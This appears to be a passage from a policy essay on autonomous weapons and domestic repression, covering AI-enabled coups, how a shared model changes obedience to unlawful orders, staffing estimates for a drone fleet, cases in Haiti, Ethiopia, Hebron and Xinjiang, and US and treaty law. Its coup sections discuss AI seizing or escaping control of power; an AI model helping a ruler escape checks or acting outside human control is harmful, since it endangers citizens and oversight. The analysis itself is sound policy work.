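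*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automating the military would weaken soldiers' ability to restrain a ruler by threatening a coup or refusing orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could therefore cement his power with a loyal force of drones and robots. Davidson considers this danger greater in China and Russia than in democracies, because Chinese and Russian leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

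A regime also needs people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. If AI did most of the work, strikes would put much less pressure on a government. And if a government drew most of its income from a few AI companies, it would depend less on ordinary taxpayers, much like governments that rely on oil revenue. Both effects would require AI to replace a large part of the workforce, so they are further off than armed drones.

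### Twenty units and one shared model

Shared software can make a group of machines more likely to all carry out an unlawful order, even if each machine is no more likely to obey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order succeeds only if all 20 units carry it out, and that each obeys with probability 0.9. On average 18 units obey, whether or not they decide independently. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 are machines running the same model and facing the same situation, they obey together 90 per cent of the time and refuse together 10 per cent of the time.

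The difference is large only because the order needs every unit. If any 16 of the 20 were sufficient, enough independent units would obey about 96 per cent of the time, and the ruler would do slightly worse with the shared model. China's leaders were in a similar position in 1989, when they could work around the units that faltered. A shared model helps a ruler most when every unit is needed, for instance when one has to hold the airport, another the television station and another the parliament.

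Real soldiers do not decide independently, since officers try to guess what other officers will do. Suppose that nine times out of ten, all 20 units expect the order to succeed, and each then obeys with probability 0.99. The rest of the time they expect it to fail, and each obeys with probability 0.09. Each unit still obeys 90 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that all 20 obey is about 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if they decided independently. Replacing the soldiers with weapons that share one model would raise that chance to 90 per cent, a much smaller increase than if the soldiers had decided independently.

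Soldiers' expectations can change during a coup. A televised vote in parliament or a president seen hiding can persuade all of them that an order to use force will fail. A model controlling weapons might not respond to such events unless its developers had trained it to. A ruler with a private copy of the model could also test the order beforehand in as many simulated situations as he liked. Asking a general whether he would obey is much more dangerous, because the general may report the conversation.

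Using the same model in every unit can also work against the ruler. Suppose each unit refuses an unlawful order with probability 0.9, and the ruler needs only one willing unit to fire on a crowd. If 20 units decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will agree. If they share a model and so all make the same choice, the chance is 10 per cent, and it would be 1 per cent for a model that refused 99 times out of 100. A model that reliably refuses unlawful orders could therefore protect a crowd better than soldiers do. It could also stop generals from overthrowing an elected government, as long as nobody could retrain or replace it before giving the order.

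### What such a force would still need

Ukraine's experience suggests that obtaining enough drones would not be the main obstacle. Ukrainian factories already fit tens of thousands of drones a month with guidance modules, and a government with a similar industry could equip a force for its capital within weeks. It is harder to estimate how many people would be needed to keep the force running, because armies do not publish staffing figures for such fleets.

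For a rough estimate, suppose a government wants 1,000 small armed drones over its capital at all times. If each flies for 30 minutes and then needs 90 minutes to recharge and get ready, the government needs 4,000 drones making 48,000 flights a day. That is ten times the daily average of strike missions that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported for autumn 2026, although most of the Ukrainian drones did not come back.

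If each flight takes three minutes of handling, the work fills 300 eight-hour shifts a day. If one flight in a hundred leads to a two-hour repair, mechanics fill another 120. Perhaps 80 more people would look after the ammunition, software, radio network and command centre, bringing the total to about 500 people a day. If the force lost one drone per thousand flights, it would need to replace 48 a day, or about 1,400 a month, a small part of what Ukrainian factories produce.

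The force would need far fewer people if the drones stayed parked. Fixed cameras could watch the streets while 4,000 charged drones waited in boxes on rooftops. If each drone needed a ten-minute weekly check, about a dozen people a day could do all the checks. Unattended charging stations already exist. A government that only wanted to be able to attack a crowd quickly would choose this arrangement, and residents might hardly notice it until a protest.

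The drones would also depend on data and communications. If each of the 1,000 in the air sent two megabits of video a second, the network would have to carry two gigabits a second. A modern city's network could manage this, but it depends on masts, cables and electricity that other people maintain. To hunt particular opponents, the force would need photographs, addresses and telephone records. Software can reduce the staff needed to turn such data into targets, as the Maven system did for an American corps. A rule that a person must approve every attack would require more staff again. At the earlier example's rate of 20 reviewers per 100 drones, the force would need 200 reviewers at a time, or 600 a day.

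These drones could not search a flat, guard a prisoner or run a ministry, so the government would still need police and soldiers for such work, or robots much better than today's. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and might one day cost less than $1. Cheap robots would help a ruler only if they could do this work, and no government is known to have replaced its infantry or police with robots.

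### Who could still stop it

If a tenth of the 300 handlers stayed at home, the government might have 100 fewer drones in the air, and it could train replacements in a few days. An engineer who controls the software updates or the radio network, however, might be able to ground the whole force. If 20 people have this power and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of using it to resist an unlawful order, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. If the ruler cuts the group to five carefully chosen people, each with a 1 per cent chance, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

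The number of people who could refuse to cooperate matters less than what each could do and how easily the ruler could choose them. Five engineers are easier to watch, pay and threaten than five thousand soldiers, but they could also demand a great deal. A dictator who no longer had to bargain with his generals might instead have to bargain with the head of the agency that holds the passwords, or with a foreign supplier that could withhold spare parts.

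A dictator with an automated army would also have to worry about hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack could give the attacker control of the army's weapons, whereas a bomb could only destroy them. Such an attack could bring down the dictator, but it could also put someone worse in control of the same weapons.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to Forethought's argument is that the AI it describes does not exist. Defenders of the argument answer that such AI may arrive before legislatures have prepared for it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if progress continued at the same pace for another year or two, companies would probably have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sells this technology and may be too optimistic about it. Even if he is right, AI in a data centre cannot physically arrest anyone, and robots that can might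 take longer to develop.

A more modest version of the argument requires only drones with abilities closer to those of the weapons in Ukraine than to those of a superhuman strategist. A ruler with 500 loyal guards can protect a palace but cannot control a city full of protesters. If drones could disperse the crowds, the guards could make the arrests. This version seems more urgent, but it is also less extreme, because the ruler would still depend on several hundred people who might change sides.

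Sceptics also point out that the plotters would not be the only ones with such machines. The navy and neighbouring countries might have their own drones. This could be an obstacle in an ordinary military coup, since a general who controls one service cannot count on the others, but it is less of an obstacle to a president who lawfully commands all of them. Davidson adds that opponents could ask their own AI for advice but could not install it on robots that the government controls. Foreign governments might have enough drones to intervene, but they have often stayed out of coups in other countries.

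People could try to disable the machines by cutting power lines, blocking the roads to depots or jamming radio signals. Military AI can also be hacked and manipulated, according to an article on Just Security, and the machines' batteries run out. A large and well-organized population might exhaust a small force, especially if technicians helped.

Jamming would work best against drones that depend on remote instructions. If the government makes them fully autonomous to get around the jamming, it can no longer call them back or redirect them when the crowd moves, and they may attack its own supporters. This is a serious drawback for a ruler who wants to appear legitimate. But protesters lack the factories and electronic-warfare units that Ukraine and Russia use against each other's drones, and the government could arrest anyone caught with a jammer. Disrupting the drones would make automated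 repression more expensive and less precise, but might not prevent it.

Governments do not need autonomous weapons to repress people, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing and Dili, and many dictators have stayed in power for decades with ordinary police. For a regime that already has enough willing troops, autonomous weapons might only make killing easier. They would make the biggest difference where soldiers would otherwise refuse, which includes established democracies as well as dictatorships whose armies are about to abandon them. Automation therefore threatens even the countries with the best safeguards, and their own history gives them little warning of it.

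Plotters who use AI to seize power also take a risk, because they have to trust it to hand that power over to them. Davidson and a colleague discussed this problem with readers of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that summarizes their report. Most people would oppose the coup, so the leader could hardly ask them to supervise the machines. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead and leave no one in control of the machines.

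One of the readers worried that a president could also use the fear of coups as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies, and so gain the control that warnings about coups were supposed to prevent. The danger is real because a government usually has to enforce the rules that restrain it. This is a reason to judge any safeguard by who would have the power to switch the machines off, retrain them or replace their overseers.

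## Armed robots and drones already used inside countries

Governments have already used robots and drones to kill people inside their own countries. Leaving mines aside, a person chose the target in every confirmed case. The closest software has come to choosing targets is in Xinjiang, western China, where it flags people for police to investigate and often detain.

### The Dallas robot and San Francisco's vote

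On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas, Texas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated for hours. The police chief, David Brown, then approved a plan to attach about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot. Officers steered the robot close to Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

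The robot made no decisions, and it was clear who was responsible for using it. Brown publicly took responsibility and said he would do the same again, and in 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. This is about as strong a case for an armed robot as police could have, because Johnson had already killed five people and might have killed any officer who went in after him. But a robot also weakens the usual reason for shooting a suspect, that an officer's life is in danger. If nobody has to stand in the line of fire, the police may be able to wait longer.

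In 2022, San Francisco debated whether to let its police kill with robots, which they had never done. A California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for military equipment, and a city supervisor drafted a rule against using robots to apply force. The police replaced it with wording that allowed them to kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other option. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosives against an armed suspect. On November 29, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy eight to three, on condition that only senior officers could authorize such an attack. After a week of protests and national news coverage, the board voted to forbid lethal use temporarily and sent the question back to a committee.

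### Haiti's explosive drones

Haiti's government uses remote-controlled weapons on a far larger scale. Gangs hold much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In 2025 the national police had at most 8,000 active officers for almost 12 million people, according to América TeVé's *Expertos advierten que Haití debe prepararse para la salida de fuerzas extranjeras*. In March 2025, a government task force formed two days earlier raided a gang leader's stronghold, reportedly with explosive drones, and the prime minister praised the attack, according to JURIST's *Haiti police launch raid on Port-au-Prince gang stronghold* (2025).

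The task force combines Haitian police with foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) counts almost 200 contractors. The task force flies first-person-view drones loaded with explosives. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) confirms that operators control the flight and the weapon, so a human is in the loop for every strike.

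Outsiders know much less about who chooses the targets. HaitiLibre's *Kamikaze drones in Haiti are essential* reports that the prime minister directs the task force, but the official it quotes declined to give details. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

On September 20, 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex where children had gathered because a gang leader was giving out presents for his birthday. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people who were not members of any criminal group, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. The Star-Telegram reports that the drone missed its intended target. Better aim might have saved some of these children, but someone had also decided to attack the gang leader while children were gathered there.

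### How many people the Haitian drones have killed

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations in Haiti between March 1, 2025, and January 21, 2026. Of the dead, 43 adults and 17 children were reportedly not members of criminal groups. A Human Rights Watch researcher said the organization could not verify whether the other 1,183 were gang members, according to *Most Victims of Haiti’s Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians* (Ross, 2026). Ross writes for a newspaper sympathetic to the gangs' coalition. The claim in his title is as unproven as the claim that most victims were gang members, because nobody has established who most of the dead were.

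Ross also argues that figures from BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, add up to only about 400 drone deaths in 2025, a third of the Human Rights Watch total, but he seems to have misread them. He counts 115 deaths in the first quarter, 236 in the second, and only 18 and 19 for the rest of the year. The 19 are just the residents with no gang links. BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) attributes 917 deaths in the last quarter to security operations against gangs, 498 of them to ground operations, which leaves about 419 for drones and helicopters. The UN total for 2025 is therefore at least 770, even without the third quarter. The Human Rights Watch total also includes three weeks of January, when strikes were frequent, so the two sources are much closer than Ross suggests.

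Later figures cover only people whom the UN does not link to gangs. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that drones killed or injured 69 of them from January to March 2026. BINUH's August report, also titled *Haiti* (2026), counts nine from April to June, including six children. For July to September, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports at least four people killed and ten injured. Il Post attributes a recent slowdown in strikes partly to gangs leaving central districts that the drones had often attacked.

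Nobody is known to have been held accountable for any of these deaths. In its report on late 2025, BINUH said it had no information about any investigation by the authorities into deaths caused by the security forces' operations or the company. In the following quarter, BINUH told the police inspectorate about alleged summary executions of 33 people by officers, and the inspectorate opened investigations into all of them. A Haitian police officer who shoots a suspect therefore seems more likely to be investigated than a contractor who kills one with a drone.

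The contractors' own governments have not filled this gap. In August 2025, an American official told Fortune (2025) that the US government neither funded nor oversaw the Vectus contract, although the State Department had licensed the company to export defence services to Haiti. By July 2026, American security officials were planning closer ties with the company, according to *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm* (Morland, 2026).

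### Ethiopia's strikes on its own territory

Ethiopia's government used larger armed drones, bought abroad, in its war against forces from the northern region of Tigray. On January 7, 2022, a drone bombed a school compound in the town of Dedebit where displaced Tigrayans were sheltering. Human Rights Watch found that the strike killed at least 57 civilians and identified the remains of the weapon as a Turkish-made guided bomb. With drones of this type, a crew on the ground picks the target on a screen and releases the bomb, which steers itself to the marked point. The government has not publicly named who ordered the strike, and no commander is known to have faced trial for it.

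The war in Tigray ended in November 2022, but the Ethiopian government kept its drones. When militias in the neighbouring Amhara region rebelled the next year, the army used drones against them too, and needed no new weapon or supplier to do so. The UN human rights office counted 248 civilians killed in 18 drone attacks in Amhara between August and December 2023.

### The turret in Hebron

In September 2022, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the army had installed a remotely operated turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. The turret can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Palestinians in Hebron are not Israeli citizens, but the army polices them much as a government polices its own residents.

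The turret's maker, Smart Shooter, is known for rifle sights that follow a moving target. The operator marks the target and presses the trigger, and the software delays the shot until it calculates that the shot will hit. The turret also uses image processing to track people, but a soldier chooses whom to fire at, so there is still a human in the loop. Unlike the robot in Dallas, the turret does part of the aiming itself.

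The army described the turret as a trial and said it would not fire live ammunition. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that similar turrets overlooked the al-Aroub refugee camp, where residents complained of frequent tear gas. A soldier at a screen has no reason to fear a thrown stone, so he could be more patient before firing. But firing is also easier for him, and no published record of the turrets' shots shows which effect is stronger.

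### Xinjiang's policing platform

Chinese police in Xinjiang use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. Most of the people it targets are Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials use with the platform. The platform gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, compares it with a set of rules, and sends officials to question anyone who matches. A person could match by using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having certain foreign apps on their phone.

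Many of the rules were simple. For example, the app could prompt an official to investigate someone who drove a car registered to another person. An autonomous weapon's target profile works in a similar way, but a match releases a munition instead of sending a police officer. The platform is a decision-support system because people formally decided whom to hold and made the arrests.

It is doubtful that they decided much. According to a leaked police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Together, these were about two-thirds of the people flagged.

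The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. A policeman who privately thought a case absurd could still write a lenient report, but his superiors could more easily see if he ignored an instruction or took too long. Such software could weaken the quiet shirking that mattered in Seoul, though the government still needed many police. Officials wrote the rules, the platform picked the people and the police detained them, so officials and police could easily blame each other or the platform. No senior official is known to have stood trial for the detentions.

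### The search for a fully autonomous case

There is no publicly confirmed case of a government using a fully autonomous, target-seeking weapon against its own population. The closest candidate is in Libya, where government forces used Kargu-2 drones against other Libyans. As described earlier, it has not been established that those drones chose their own targets.

Mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, are an exception. Myanmar's army has laid many in its war against resistance groups, which also lay them. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by anti-mine campaigners, recorded 1,003 people killed or injured there by mines and unexploded munitions in 2023, more than in any other country.

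The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no country has used autonomous drones against its own people, because an outsider who sees a drone explode cannot tell whether a pilot or software chose the target. The task force in Haiti would not have to replace its fleet to let software choose targets. Il Post describes its drones as similar to those in Ukraine, where factories already add guidance modules to such drones. No report suggests that the task force has added them.

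### Whether the machines spare officers and bystanders

Police and governments argue that a machine can go where an officer would probably be killed, and can strike one dangerous person without a gun battle in the street. In *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026), Prince says that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and kill its occupants, and that drones and quicker air support have stopped this. His contract gives him an interest in saying so, but others support part of the argument. Diego Da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told HaitiLibre that the drones had been a "game changer" because they reach deep into gang strongholds. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that they had helped police capture a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, where gangs killed 164 civilians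 in July and August.

According to UN figures for late 2025, bystanders made up a smaller share of the people harmed by drones than of those harmed in ground operations. In ground operations, 147 of the 789 people killed or injured, or about 19 per cent, had no gang links. Subtracting the ground operations from BINUH's totals leaves about 590 people killed or injured from the air, of whom 32, or about 5 per cent, had no such links. This difference would strongly support the use of drones if the classification were reliable, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a man killed in a gang's territory belonged to the gang. Human Rights Watch could not tell for most of the dead. The comparison also assumes that police would otherwise have raided the same places on foot, when they might not have entered many of them at all.

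The claim that the drones protect officers is easier to believe. Three policemen died in that quarter's operations, in which at least 917 people were killed. But the drones also endanger the forces that use them. One went off by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). El Salvador sent troops with their own explosive drones in October 2026, and three of its soldiers died while handling one.

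Drones cannot hold a neighbourhood after an attack. Global Issues reports that gang members gradually returned to Bel Air and La Saline after the security forces had driven them out. Killings across Haiti fell from 1,642 in the first quarter of 2026 to 1,167 in the third, but these figures include people the security forces killed, so fewer strikes alone would have lowered them somewhat.

### Distance, routine and public opposition

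Drones let Haiti's government kill people in places that its police could seldom enter, but an exploding drone cannot arrest a suspect who gives up, as a policeman can. The UN human rights office said that some or even most of the drone and helicopter attacks could be described as targeted killings of people identified in advance, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos of strikes and saw nobody who appeared to be committing violence or posing an immediate threat. These attacks do not show that distance makes killing easier to order, because the UN office also recorded 247 actual or attempted summary executions over roughly the same period.

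Emergency measures became routine in Haiti and Ethiopia. Paton Walsh and Hu report that the Haitian task force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026. In late 2025 the company's operations spread from Port-au-Prince and Kenscoff to places such as Cabaret and Pétion-Ville. In the United States, however, no second police killing like the one in Dallas is widely known. One likely reason is that the Dallas siege ended the same night, whereas the Haitian and Ethiopian governments were fighting continuing conflicts.

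Public opposition reversed the decision in San Francisco, where reversing it was easy. The police had never used a robot to kill, the board had to vote in public, and its members wanted to be re-elected. In Haiti, the deaths of children at the birthday party caused anger, but drone operations rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and January 21. Many Haitians may also have wanted the strikes to continue. América TeVé, reporting on the International Crisis Group's research, says people there regard explosive drones as a necessary evil.

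## What the law requires in war and at home

In most countries, a drone strike like those in Haiti could fall under either of two sets of rules. In an armed conflict, the laws of war let soldiers kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, even if they are asleep. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law lets police kill only to protect life. Neither set of rules contains a general ban on autonomous weapons.

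### What the laws of war ask of a machine

Attackers in war have three main duties toward civilians: to distinguish them from combatants, to avoid causing them disproportionate harm and to take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An autonomous weapon has only its target profile to go by, so the profile must fit military targets and little else in the area the weapon will search. In the earlier example of a town with 50 fighters, the software flagged 47 of them and 199 other people. The law sets no permitted error rate, but an army that attacked everyone flagged would break the rule. The same software might be good enough on a front line from which civilians have fled.

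Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A drone can count the people near a fuel truck, but the value of destroying the truck depends on the battle. Destroying it might stop an armoured column in the morning but achieve nothing after the column surrenders that afternoon. To be cautious, a commander could instruct the drone not to attack any truck with a person within 50 metres, but it would then leave some trucks that the army could lawfully destroy.

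Precautions include checking the target as far as feasible, choosing the weapon and the moment that endanger civilians least, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The last duty is hardest to meet with a weapon that has no radio link. An army might argue that jamming made supervision impossible, but that argument would be weaker if the army had bought drones without radios to save money.

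Lawyers disagree about whether the machine must be able to make these judgments itself. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can, according to Anews. Under the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, the rules bind people and not weapons, so a machine need not understand proportionality if the commander who launches it has judged the attack properly.

The Pentagon's reading seems right, since nobody expects an artillery shell to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But it is stricter than it sounds, because a commander who launches a drone for an hour has to judge in advance every attack it might make. A ship's captain can do this for a missile-defence gun, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a day-long search of a town.

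### How the Pentagon's directive works

Pentagon policy adds a layer of review. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012, and the latest update known to the Congressional Research Service (2026) was in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Today notes that the directive does not clearly define this phrase. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, and a careful decision to launch may be enough.

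Suppose a company offers the Pentagon the hundred drones from the earlier example, which search a town and attack armed people on their own. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Engineers then have to test the drones in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The drones must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask an operator.

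Before the army can field the drones, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve them again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Pentagon lawyers also review whether the drones are legal. If the army later wants to use them against a substantially different set of targets, or the company substantially changes the algorithm, the drones need both approvals again. A piloted drone also needs both approvals if it receives new software to select its own targets.

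Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only when used against "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. These are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, including uncrewed ones, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The army would therefore need the senior officials' approval for a turret that fired tear gas at a crowd without an operator's command. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need.

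Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The three officials can approve any lawful weapon that passes its tests, including the hundred drones. All three officials work under the defence secretary or the president, who can remove them.

Outsiders can hardly tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about the reviews that got few answers. Congress has since required an annual report on the weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

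The evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its wider AI guidelines is not encouraging. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Congress's watchdog surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

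### The revision and the Senate's bill

Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), orders a new version of the directive and a review of it every year. The directive had no fixed review schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The new version is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as one that exercises authority for "a lawful objective", but it doesn't specify what a weapon should do when an order is unlawful, or who decides.

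Military doctrine is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April. According to the principles, AI will initiate actions while people monitor it, and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's response is hard to reconcile with guns that automatically shoot down missiles, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

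In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the review process into law. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also log failures and near misses. The bill would bar autonomous systems from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. As of October, Congress had not settled the final bill, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

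### Where the treaty talks stand

On September 4, 2026, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. After three years of work, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the text was not yet public.

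An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is narrower than the ICRC's definition. A government could argue that the draft does not cover a drone if a person identified the possible targets and the software only selected among them. The word "lethal" might also exclude a drone that fires rubber bullets.

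The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the group's work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they finished early on November 21 with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

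Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 members of the convention. Many supporters want something less than a total ban. The ICRC, for example, would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

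According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Turkey does not want a treaty either. In another United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that the text's references to human control create no new legal standard.

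The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, but they are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states voted in its disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five states that voted against it. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023.

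China and India were not among the five opponents, but neither has reliably supported a treaty. China abstained on the 2023 resolution. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want. India voted against the 2023 resolution and has called a binding treaty premature.

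Opponents of a treaty argue, with good reason, that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a person or software selects a drone's targets, and a government could change this with an update after they leave. A treaty might therefore restrain mainly the states that keep their promises. It could still help, because it would give officers and suppliers a clear rule to cite when they refuse to use or supply the weapons, and many buyers would be states that prefer to stay within the law.

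Even a binding protocol might not protect people from their own government. The convention applies to civil wars as well as wars between states, but its first article excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". Rules for weapons can be looser at home than in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on a crowd.

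### When human rights law allows killing

Outside armed conflict, the main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids governments to take life arbitrarily. UN principles from 1990 explain what this means for police. Officers may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They should try less dangerous means first, and should normally identify themselves and give a clear warning before they fire.

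A target profile cannot easily express this standard. In war, a vehicle may be a lawful target simply because it is an enemy tank, but a police officer at home has to judge what one person is about to do and whether anything short of killing would prevent it. Suppose 20,000 people attend a protest in one of the many American states where carrying a rifle in public is legal. Two hundred of them bring rifles, and five of those intend to shoot someone. A drone that recognized rifles perfectly and killed everyone holding one would kill 195 people who had done nothing wrong.

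In 2020, the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, issued a general comment on peaceful assembly. It states that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against people at an assembly. This is the clearest international statement against such use, but a general comment interprets the treaty and does not itself bind governments. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that American courts cannot enforce it without further legislation.

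Governments can also try to move a situation from the rules for policing to the rules for war. An armed conflict inside a country requires sustained fighting against an organized armed group, so a protest does not qualify, however violent it becomes. But the government is the first to classify the situation. In 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and used this claim to justify deadly strikes on boats at sea. Many legal scholars rejected the claim, but the strikes continued. A ruler could try the same at home by describing protesters as an armed group, and a court might take months to rule on it.

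### American limits on soldiers at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison, though prosecutors have hardly ever brought charges under the act. It now also covers the navy, air force, marines and space force, and National Guard troops when they are under the president's command rather than a governor's.

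Congress wrote the Posse Comitatus Act to restrain soldiers, so it is less effective against machines. Another federal law lets the Pentagon lend equipment to civilian police. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), which arose from the siege of Wounded Knee in South Dakota, a federal judge held that using soldiers in an active police role violates the act but supplying military equipment does not. When a tank needed a trained army crew, this distinction kept most of the army's power away from the police. A drone that flies and selects targets by itself may need only a police officer to launch it.

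The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that let a president use troops at a state's request, to enforce federal law when ordinary court proceedings cannot, or to protect constitutional rights when a state fails to. The best argument for this power is its use in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, when the governor had used the National Guard to keep black students out of a high school and President Eisenhower sent the army to get them in. But the law does not define an insurrection or set a time limit, and courts have traditionally left it largely to the president to decide whether there is an insurrection.

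Recent rulings have concerned narrower powers. In June 2025, Trump sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. In September, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by controlling crowds and blocking traffic. An appeals court paused his order while it considered the case.

The Supreme Court considered a similar deployment near Chicago in *Trump v. Illinois*, an interim order of December 23, 2025. Trump had relied on a law that lets a president take over a state's National Guard if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The administration took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers. The Court said the phrase probably means the regular military, so the president could use this law only where soldiers could lawfully enforce the law, which is rare. Justice Brett Kavanaugh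 noted that the decision might lead presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard. After the order, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president commands its Guard. In November 2025, Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the deployment of Guard troops there was unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue during the appeal. All these cases were about whether the president could send people, and no judge had to consider which weapons might accompany or replace them.

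### One drone over a protest

Suppose a government agency flies an armed drone over a protest in an American city. The drone has a target profile for people holding guns. Nobody approves the individual shots, and the drone kills a woman carrying a tripod.

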